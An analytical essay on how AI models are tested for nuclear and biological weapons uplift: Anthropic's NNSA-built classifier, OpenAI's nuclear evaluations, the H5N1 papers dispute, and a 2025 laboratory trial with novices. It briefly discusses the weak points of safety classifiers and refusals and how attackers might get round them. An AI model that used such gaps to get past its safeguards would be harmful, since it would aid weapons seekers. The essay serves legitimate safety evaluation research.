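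4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the cycle.

Anthropic didn't state the classification level of the list of indicators. The list was probably controlled but unclassified, since Anthropic used it to build a filter for ordinary commercial traffic. It still isn't public, so outside scientists can't check whether the indicators are any good.

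The artificial prompts solved a problem that Anthropic described as harder than the technical work. The NNSA couldn't share classified material, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. The invented conversations contained neither, so both sides could look at them. But this meant testing the classifier on what Anthropic's staff and the NNSA imagined people would type.

### What an outsider can work out from the results

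In preliminary testing on artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and labelled the other 5.2% benign. It flagged none of the benign prompts, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful and had to be corrected.

Anthropic published only percentages, but some arithmetic gives a fair idea of the counts behind them. Let $h$ be the share of test prompts that were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the missed share of the harmful prompts has to account for the whole 3.8% of wrong labels:

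$$0.052 \times h = 0.038, \quad \text{so} \quad h \approx 0.73$$

About 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300. The counts below are a reconstruction that fits all of these figures, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
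| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The test produced no false alarms in 85 benign conversations, but a classifier that flags 3.5% of such conversations would produce the same result about one time in 20. The true false-alarm rate could therefore still be a few percent, even on conversations just like the ones in the test. The miss rate is similarly uncertain, since 12 misses out of 231 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 9%.

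A false-alarm rate of a few percent would matter a great deal in practice, because hardly anyone who talks to Claude about nuclear physics is trying to build a weapon. Suppose users hold 100,000 conversations on nuclear topics and 10 of them are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of these. If it also flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about 99% of the flagged conversations would be innocent. This problem could not show up in the test set, because nearly three quarters of the prompts there were harmful.

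False alarms appeared once Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons back in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic caught the mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. The company concluded that real conversations fall into grey areas that artificial ones don't capture well. It didn't say how many false alarms there were, so outsiders can't estimate the real rate.

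The classifier also caught some prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying questions and didn't know the classifier was running. This is decent evidence that it works outside the test set, at least on prompts that Anthropic's staff would consider dangerous. A trained physicist who asked narrow questions over several weeks and never mentioned a weapon would be much harder to catch. The government's old argument about compilation applies here, since each question might be harmless on its own.

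### Is there anything for the filter to protect?

In an October 2025 WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked whether the classifier would work. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to the institute's notice of the article, she called Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

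Anthropic's argument is mostly about future models. When it announced the classifier, the company argued that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether those models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. A year earlier, in a statement that Zhang and Henderson quote, Anthropic had said it was "substantially closer" to real risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That statement groups several dangers together, so readers can't tell from it how much of the worry was nuclear.

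Khlaaf is right that a model can't recall a document it never saw, but the three Livermore physicists hadn't seen the secrets either, and they designed a bomb that weapons designers thought would work. If a model can do the same kind of reasoning, keeping secrets out of its training data isn't enough. The classifier can also be useful when the model has little knowledge of weapons, because it is meant to identify people who are trying to develop one, and a company might want to know about them whatever Claude told them.

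Neither reply shows that the Claude of 2025 could have helped anyone build a bomb, which is what Khlaaf doubted. The NNSA's findings could settle this. If its experts spent a year getting only errors and textbook physics from Claude, the classifier was a precaution against later models, but if they got something worse, it was urgent. Anthropic's critics have to argue without knowing what the experts found, and Anthropic can't answer them fully even if the findings support its position.

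### OpenAI's tests without classified data

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published far more about its own nuclear tests, which it could do because it had used no secrets. It stated in its *o1 System Card* (2024), a public account of safety tests on its o1 model, that it had not used any US classified information or Restricted Data. It added that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

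OpenAI ran three tests:

- Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological matters held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had no training to refuse dangerous requests. They rated 32 conversations Low risk and 10 Medium.
- The model answered 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, including some weapons physics. The released version did 20% better than the older GPT-4o.
- It answered another 87 multiple-choice questions that were meant to require expert and tacit knowledge, and the released version got 70% right.

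Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer with a fellowship at MIT, wrote both sets of questions. From this evidence, OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It noted again that it could base this judgment only on what it was able to test.

The ratings show where a lack of classified knowledge causes problems. Specialists first rated four of the 42 conversations High, but other specialists then lowered all four to Medium or Low. The ratings of about a tenth of the conversations, the ones first judged most worrying, therefore depended on which expert read them. The later reviewers may have been right, but the group had agreed not to use classified information, so it could only resolve the disagreement with more opinions. Someone who could consult the weapons data might have known which rating was correct.

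OpenAI recruited the specialists partly for their experience in government and industry, but didn't state whether any had held a security clearance. If some had, it is harder to separate a secret assessment from an open one, because a former weapons scientist can disclose nothing and still remember which answers are correct.

Other weaknesses had little to do with secrecy. OpenAI gave no human score to compare with the model's 70%, so the figure can't be used to measure uplift, although the same document included experts' scores for several of the biology tests. The conclusion also concerned the released model, which had refused every prompt rated Medium or High. The conclusion therefore partly reflects the model's safeguards, and an attacker who got round the refusals would get more help than it suggests.

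Most of the topics in the harder set also have little to do with warhead design. They include sabotage, stealing industrial or medical radioactive sources, and evading radiation detectors. Only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, concern making a nuclear explosive. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the design secrets from Livermore and Los Alamos have little bearing on it. The risks that OpenAI could not assess were probably narrower than the phrase "nuclear and radiological" suggests, though they may have included the worst outcomes.

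#### Nuclear risk in OpenAI's later documents

Four months later, OpenAI stopped treating nuclear weapons as one of its main categories of dangerous capability. Its internal rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), require it to set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and to measure these capabilities at every covered release. Nuclear and radiological threats are now only a "research category", which carries no such duty. If a model did become dangerous in this area, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling".

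OpenAI didn't explain the change. It tracks a danger only if the danger is plausible, severe, new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and nuclear risk could have failed more than one of these criteria. Measurability is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI had just admitted that it couldn't test certain steps. If that was the reason, secrecy had the awkward effect of helping to reduce the company's routine attention to a danger it couldn't measure.

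The 2026 documents follow the same scheme. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the new models on the three tracked categories and gives no nuclear rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points that the company considers most important for safety, starting with cyberattacks, and none concerns nuclear weapons. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's AI law and others, lists nuclear and radiological risks among those the company assesses. Both can be true, since a company may assess a risk without rating it at each release, but a regulator would have good reason to ask what the assessment consists of.

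A lack of security clearances doesn't explain why OpenAI's tests had no classified data. In early 2025, within weeks of reporting that gap, the company agreed to put o1 or a similar model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. OpenAI researchers with clearances would review how the national laboratories used the model, including in work on nuclear security. The agreement covered using the model, not testing what help it could give a bomb-maker.

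### Which steps needed secrets

Civilians can write many of the questions. Hecla wrote 309 for OpenAI without using classified information. But he couldn't use secret data to check that they covered the steps where a real project would get stuck, so a model could do well on all of them but fail at something more important, or the reverse. The NNSA's experts could have chosen questions to cover those steps. It is not public whether they did, or whether their questions gave different results from Hecla's.

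The case for needing classified knowledge is strongest in grading, at least for answers about weapon design. The grader has to know the correct design, as at Livermore, and even a yes or no can reveal part of it.

A filter only has to detect that somebody is asking about weapons development, so it can flag a conversation whether or not Claude's reply is correct. The NNSA could therefore share its indicators, which point to suspicious topics and patterns without confirming that any design works. The list reveals much less than a set of correct answers would, but it still shows something about what worries the agency, and a person who sent thousands of prompts and could see which ones the classifier flagged might reconstruct part of it.

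It is less clear how much classified information improved the filter. Anthropic's own red teamers knew what a worrying prompt looked like, and Hecla's list of topics shows that an academic can name many of the danger areas. The NNSA probably helped most with questions that seem innocent to anyone who hasn't worked on weapons. One could measure the improvement by building a second classifier from open sources alone and scoring both on the same prompts against the NNSA's labels. The agency would need to release only the two scores. A similar experiment could test the graders by giving cleared and uncleared physicists the same transcripts and publishing only how often they disagree.

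For nuclear design, the first premise of the security agencies' case holds up well, since a full assessment seems to require facts that aren't public. The third premise holds up less well, because the NNSA passed on a usable product of its knowledge to a private company, although nobody has shown that it could pass on the grades in the same way. The fourth premise gets little support, because Anthropic built both the model and the filter, and the NNSA supplied expertise that Anthropic lacked.

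This division of labour depends on both sides wanting to cooperate. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 the Trump administration told all US agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not over the nuclear tests. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. If the NNSA may not run Claude, it can't test it, and Anthropic can't simply hire other weapons designers, because Livermore and Los Alamos belong to the same department.

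## How much biological weapons knowledge is secret: the bird flu papers

An AI company that wants outsiders to check its model's nuclear answers has to go to the Energy Department. For biology, it can choose from many thousands of people who work with dangerous germs at universities, hospitals, vaccine makers and veterinary laboratories. Most of them have never held a security clearance, and they learned much of what they know from journals that anyone can read. In 2011 the US government tried to keep parts of two papers on bird flu out of those journals, but it had very few ways to do so.

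### The dispute

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people and doesn't pass easily between them, but it often kills those who catch it. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea 2013), a study for Congress, reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013. Scientists didn't know whether the virus could ever spread well among mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, funded unclassified work on this question by two groups, one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin and the other under Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Each group produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

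Kawaoka sent his paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Fouchier sent his to the American journal *Science*. In the autumn of 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both. The board's voting members are outside experts in biology, law and security, and federal officials attend without a vote. The members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a joint article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they called the recommendation unprecedented for the life sciences and compared their situation to the one nuclear physicists faced in the 1940s.

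The health department asked the authors and editors to follow the recommendation. It had no authority over the journals, and Gottron and Shea mention an earlier case in which it failed to persuade a journal not to publish. This time the editors voluntarily held the papers back, and in January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work.

In February the WHO invited 22 people to Geneva, some of them directly involved in the research, to read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction wouldn't work. The methods were already in wide use, so a knowledgeable scientist could easily tell what was missing. There was also no practical way to give the details only to the laboratories that needed them.

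The people who said outsiders could have rederived the missing details had just read those details, so their judgment is weaker evidence than it looks. The same problem arose with the physicists in the *Progressive* case, who found the hydrogen bomb easy to derive once they knew how it worked. A better test would have been to give flu researchers only the redacted papers and ask them to fill the gaps.

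The NIH then asked the authors for revised papers and called the board back at the end of March. Its members heard unpublished data and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to a timeline by the National Academies.

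### What the classified briefing contributed

The board judged the same research twice and heard classified information before its second decision. Comparing the two decisions doesn't show how much that information mattered, because other things had also changed. The researchers had revised their papers, there was new information about how the virus was evolving in the wild, and the WHO meeting had rejected redaction. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) lists the classified briefing as one of several new sources of information, and Gottron and Shea point out that the board never explained how much weight it gave each factor.

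Board members disagreed about the quality of the briefing. In a leaked letter, Michael Osterholm called it one of the most incomplete and "useless" classified briefings he had ever heard, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, and he directs the infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota that runs CIDRAP News. He objected that the briefing hadn't covered the danger of irresponsible scientists repeating the work in unsafe laboratories. Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, replied that speakers from several agencies had given the briefing and that many members had told her it was "thorough and helpful", according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said members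 had received confidential information about both the benefits and the risks, as quoted in KFF Health News' *Discussion Of NSABB Recommendation To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Studies*.

Whatever was in the briefing, it didn't settle the main scientific disagreement. Intelligence can help show whether anyone would want to misuse a paper, but not how a virus behaves in ferrets. The majority thought the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's virus did appear to be both, and that his paper would help someone misuse it in the near term. Both sides had read the same revised paper and disagreed about what its data meant.

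The episode is also evidence that agencies can share secrets with civilian assessors. They briefed the board even though most of its members were university scientists. If Osterholm was right, the problem was that the agencies had little to tell the board or had looked into the wrong threats.

He also complained that some of the civilian experts who advised the board on how easily an outsider could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the decision affected their own work. Patterson answered that the board's members were experts too, chosen for their ability to give impartial advice. Still, relying on open expertise has a weakness, because the people who know a dangerous technique best are often those who use it and want to keep using it.

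### Why the government didn't classify the papers

Biology has no "born secret" law like the one Congress passed for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a booklet for people who may come across nuclear secrets, explains that Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act because nuclear weapons seemed so uniquely destructive that their spread called for extraordinary measures. Ordinary classification covers only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Executive Order 13526*, a summary of the main classification order. A biologist who makes a dangerous discovery with private money therefore isn't in the position of Howard Morland, who could produce an official secret merely by combining public facts.

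The government has more control over research it pays for, but it has chosen to use that control sparingly. President Reagan set this policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology from universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that a good deal of technology was leaking, but that open scientific communication was only a minor cause.

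The directive concerns fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It has three main rules:

- The results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".
- If national security requires control, the agency that funds the research has to use classification, and it should decide on this before it awards the grant. It should also review its grants from time to time.
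- Agencies may not restrict unclassified fundamental research in any other way, unless a statute provides for it.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article of the time, welcomed the directive but warned that it left the administration a loophole. The Defense Department later told its own agencies to follow the directive, in a memo that AAU posted as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Gottron and Shea still described the directive as federal policy in 2013.

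Under the second rule, officials must judge how dangerous a result is before anyone has it. The NIH funded the bird flu work as ordinary science, and by the time the board saw the results, authors and journals in three countries already had them. To catch such problems earlier, a March 2012 policy required agencies to regularly review the research they fund on certain dangerous germs, starting well before there is a manuscript. But the policy covered only research that the government funds or conducts.

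In 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Canadian researchers who had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. They had money from a drug company and wanted to use the virus for a vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox. No US agency had to approve the work, and the journal made the decision to publish.

Secrecy also does more harm in biology than in bomb design, because far more people, including foreign health ministries, have a peaceful use for the information. Under a 2011 agreement, countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate share samples, and the laboratories that receive them share the benefits of the research. The board's majority feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States held back results that might help with surveillance or vaccines. The minority doubted that the results would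 help much in the near term, since existing surveillance was too poor to use them.

### What is open and what is secret

Nobody has measured what share of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons is secret. Counting documents wouldn't tell us much, since one page on why a process kept failing could be more useful than a shelf of routine reports. But we can say roughly where the secrets are.

| Kind of knowledge | Open | Classified or withheld |
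|---|---|---|
| How germs spread and cause disease | Journals, textbooks, public databases | Very little |
| The US weapons programme, 1943–1969 | The Army's official history, many technical reports | Reports never released, and others withdrawn after 2001 |
| Other countries' programmes | Histories, memoirs, published inspection findings | Intelligence reports |
| Current defensive research | Most work on vaccines and treatments | Some studies of how well a germ would work as a weapon |
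| Particular attackers | Court records, studies of past attacks | Assessments of who is trying now and how far they have got |

The old US programme is the best source of practical knowledge about production and delivery, and a surprising amount of that knowledge has been public. The programme ran from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969. The Independent reported that the government was selling hundreds, if not thousands, of declassified documents to historians and researchers. The National Security Archive (2001) put the Army's official history of the programme online in the weeks after letters containing anthrax killed five people.

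In January 2002 the *New York Times* reported on the sales, and experts disagreed about how much the documents mattered. Harry Dangerfield, a retired Army colonel, wanted the government to reclassify more than 200 reports that he considered cookbooks. John Marburger, the White House science adviser, said in HeraldNet's *Germ documents debated* that they were based on biology almost 50 years old and that he wasn't sure how useful they were. Ronald Atlas, the president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, didn't want how-to manuals in circulation but thought information that could also protect public health should be released. Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* later objected that the word "cookbooks" grossly exaggerated the documents' usefulness.

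The government then began withdrawing more than 6,000 documents, mainly on making chemical and biological weapons, according to Neowin's *W.House Withdraws Documents on Germ Warfare*, which relied on the *Times*. People could still request them under the Freedom of Information Act, though with delays. Later, a researcher at the National Archives asked for the 1946 to 1956 files of Fort Detrick, the Army's main biological weapons centre. Milton Leitenberg of the University of Maryland told the Federation of American Scientists that she received 16 cartons in which a withdrawal notice had replaced every file.

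None of these figures comes with a total, so they don't show what fraction of the programme's records was ever public or is public today. Withdrawing documents also doesn't recover the copies people had already bought, so an assessor can't assume that a document missing from the archive is unavailable to an attacker or absent from a model's training data.

Less is known about current secret work. By 2003 some heads of research agencies could classify information themselves, and the Congressional Research Service (2003) thought this could allow basic research to be classified. The Department of Homeland Security set up a laboratory at Fort Detrick in the 2000s to study biological threats, and some of its work is classified. Outsiders can't tell how much the classified work adds to what journals have published.

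The agencies also have less first-hand experience with biological weapons than with nuclear ones. NNSA staff look after real warheads every day, but the United States stopped making biological weapons in 1969, and a scientist who was 25 then would be 82 now. Today's cleared specialists have the old records, defensive laboratory work and intelligence about other programmes, including the Soviet one. Defensive work can still involve practical skill. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, although a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from.

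### Can civilian biologists judge a model's answers?

People who trust civilian assessors can point to the size of the open literature. If most of the biology is public, a microbiologist without a clearance can tell whether a model's answer is correct, and usually where a beginner would go wrong. The bird flu dispute supports this, because it was about published methods and ferret data, and the people best able to argue about them worked in universities.

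The opposing view is that the small secret part is what matters. Growing a germ in a flask is ordinary science, but few civilians have reason to learn how to produce a weapon in quantity, how to spread it effectively, or which attempts failed and why. If so, a chatbot's answer might alarm a university biologist but not a weapons specialist.

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to a briefing next to the White House in 2023. They contained ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic "if properly assembled", and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The test tubes showed that an expert could collect the ingredients by following the chatbot's advice, but the officials in the room couldn't tell from this whether a beginner could assemble the ingredients.

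Hersman and Nelson think that companies and their outside advisers can't assess such threats alone because they lack classified intelligence about what states and terrorist groups are doing. They also argue that tests about pandemic viruses are a poor proxy for chemical weapons or for germs that don't spread from person to person, since the technical steps differ. They suspect that AI companies have backed away from some safety commitments partly for lack of classified data. That is possible, but they offer no direct evidence, and a company might have commercial reasons too. They don't want to hand the work to government agencies either, because the agencies lack the companies' knowledge of their models and of suspicious users. They propose joint teams cleared to see both kinds of information.

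Some arithmetic shows what a civilian would miss. Let $q_0$ be the chance of completing all the openly understood steps without the model, $q_1$ the chance with it, and $s$ the chance of succeeding at one further step that only agencies understand. If the model doesn't affect that last step, then

$$\text{uplift} = (q_1 - q_0) \times s$$

Suppose the model raises an attacker's chance of completing the open steps from 10% to 30%. The uplift is 10 percentage points if the last step's success rate, $s$, is 50%, but only 0.4 points if $s$ is 2%. A civilian can find out that the model triples the attacker's chance of success in either case, but needs $s$ to know whether that is alarming. An agency could supply a rough value for $s$ without explaining where it came from, much as it could say yes or no about a proxy task.

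Civilians who don't know a secret will overrate the danger if the secret is an obstacle to making a weapon, and underrate it if the secret is a shortcut. Underrating it is worse, because overrating it may delay a useful model but won't kill anyone. Both kinds of secret probably exist. The fear in 2002 was about shortcuts, while people who stress how hard production is mostly have obstacles in mind.

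The calculation also fails if the model can help with the secret step, and a civilian has no sure way to check whether it can. But some knowledge of failed attempts is public. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to make biological weapons in the 1990s but killed no one with them, and American researchers later interviewed its members about what had gone wrong.

### Proposals to restrict biological data

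Both sides of the bird flu vote wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who have a legitimate need for them, as an option between publication and classification. The board called the need for such a system urgent. In April 2012 Patterson wrote that work on one was continuing, but CIDRAP News reported that discussions since the board's first recommendation had led to the conclusion that nobody could build one quickly, if at all.

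AI has revived the idea. In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), submitted to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked agencies to prevent the release of "highly sensitive biological data" while keeping it available for legitimate research. The centre was mainly concerned with specialised models trained on biological data that can design proteins or genetic sequences. It also wanted tools to detect whether a developer had trained a model on highly sensitive data. The same year, Mary Ellen Callahan of Homeland Security suggested a narrower measure to FedScoop, which was to ask the owners of specialist biology and chemistry databases to check who their customers are, as banks do.

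Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, compared a version trained without certain worrying viral data with one that had it. The restricted version was worse at predicting how changes affect viral proteins, but not unduly worse on other proteins. So a cooperative developer can limit a model this way, though a developer who wants the data can still use whatever is already public.

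Restricted access is easier to manage for a database than for a journal article, because the database's owner can check each user and record what they download. Any civilian assessor can currently repeat a test of a protein model, because the centre's recommended method relies on 217 laboratory datasets that are already available. If future datasets of this kind were restricted, assessors would need permission to see them, but a vetting scheme could grant it without requiring a security clearance.

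## Measuring biological uplift without secrets: the 2025 laboratory trial

Because so much biology is public, a civilian group can measure part of a model's uplift directly by giving some beginners a model and others only the internet, then comparing how they do in a real laboratory. The largest such trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that participants with models were no more likely to finish the main tasks than those without.

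### Why a quiz isn't enough

Biologists learn much of their craft at the bench. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera describes this learning as muscle memory and sense memory picked up from a mentor. Written instructions don't fully replace it, partly because they come from one laboratory. Someone with different water, equipment and chemicals has to adapt them, and knowing what to change takes experience.

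Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, recorded oral histories of Cold War biological weapons programmes. She and Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, have long argued that documents and materials are of limited use without people who have done similar work. A chatbot might lower this barrier by answering a novice's questions as a patient mentor would. But in *Bio hazards*, a press article on AI and biological weapons, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

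Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is a good reason not to assume that amateurs always fail at laboratory work, but he didn't have to keep organisms alive, as biological work often requires.

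A written test can't settle this disagreement. A person can choose the right answer about cell culture and then contaminate the cells, or choose the wrong answer and then learn the correct technique from a video. In a laboratory, an assessor can check whether the cells are alive.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial's 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more than the average member of the public. The organisers randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using the models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks without help from other people.

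The tasks were proxies that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The other two tested whether participants could measure small volumes of liquid and quantities of genetic material.

The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked their questions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team registered its main measure in advance, so it couldn't pick a more striking one after seeing the data.

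That measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, but chance could easily produce a gap this small in either direction. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from about 10 points worse with models to about 7 points better.

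Nearly everyone had expected more successes. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that many more people would finish, and a panel of biologists and experienced forecasters was also too optimistic:

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
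| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect as large as a doubling in the odds of success.

The other results mostly favoured the model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the team divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but not finish the hardest work within eight weeks.

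### What an estimate of 1.4 allows

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would make a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5%.

Suppose 20% of novices could complete some task with the internet alone. The central estimate implies that 28% could do it with a model, but the interval around that estimate runs from 15% to 52%. At the low end, a quarter fewer novices succeed with the model than without it. At the high end, more than half succeed, up from one in five. A government might reasonably ignore the first possibility, but it would want to know about the second before anybody released the model.

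The estimate also deserves less weight than the main result because the team chose the method afterwards. But it uses information that the main result leaves out. The comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% counts someone who completed two core tasks and nearly completed the third as a failure.

It would also be a mistake to treat 2.62 as a limit on the uplift for a whole weapons project. It applies to one task, and an attacker has to complete many. If a model made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of

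$$1.42^3 \approx 2.9$$

The trial doesn't show such compounding. For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But the participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain their own materials or join the tasks into one continuous project, and nobody knows how much an AI model would have helped with those.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

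Many readers took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects us, and some of the data fits this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, or any other resource, which makes sense if they most needed to see someone handle the equipment. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Over the weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

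But the models also gave many wrong answers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. They work with SecureBio, a non-profit that writes many of the biology tests AI companies use, and did the analysis with the RAND research institute. Before doing any laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, a problem they could solve entirely on a computer.

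In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials and 12 of them succeeded, so most appeared to have failed because they lacked manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right pieces and a method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, almost twice the 21% from the original count.

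The 41% may overstate how easy the manual work was, since the people who chose correctly were probably already more capable. Still, for roughly half of the people who requested materials, something had gone wrong before manual skill could determine the outcome. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Better models could remove this obstacle without improving anyone's manual skills.

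Participants in the trial mostly used models that developers have since replaced several times, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. As of November 2026, no one seems to have published a completed laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past work, including an eight-person laboratory study by Anthropic, which found no evidence of uplift, and a ten-person pilot, which tended to favour the model group but was too small to show much. The 2025 trial therefore remains the best evidence on hands-on uplift. Repeating it with newer models would take months, and developers might well have replaced those models too by the time it finished.

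### Tests without a laboratory

Developers therefore rely mainly on faster tests, which make models look much more useful. In a study of 57 novices doing computer-based biology tasks, those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, reported that novices with models beat trained experts on several of the tests. Anthropic's planning exercise for Claude Opus 4, in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, gave an uplift ratio of 2.53.

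These studies used models from the same generation as the laboratory trial, so newer technology doesn't explain the higher figures. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because answering a question accurately isn't the same as finishing an experiment. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reasonably concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A real project needs both, in proportions that depend on the weapon.

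The cheapest test has no human participants. Experts write questions about laboratory problems, and the developer checks whether the model answers them correctly. Anthropic reported that within a year Claude went from below to comfortably above the level of leading experts on SecureBio's virology test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 13 models with publicly downloadable weights scored between 48% and 61% on a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, while the median expert scored below 31%.

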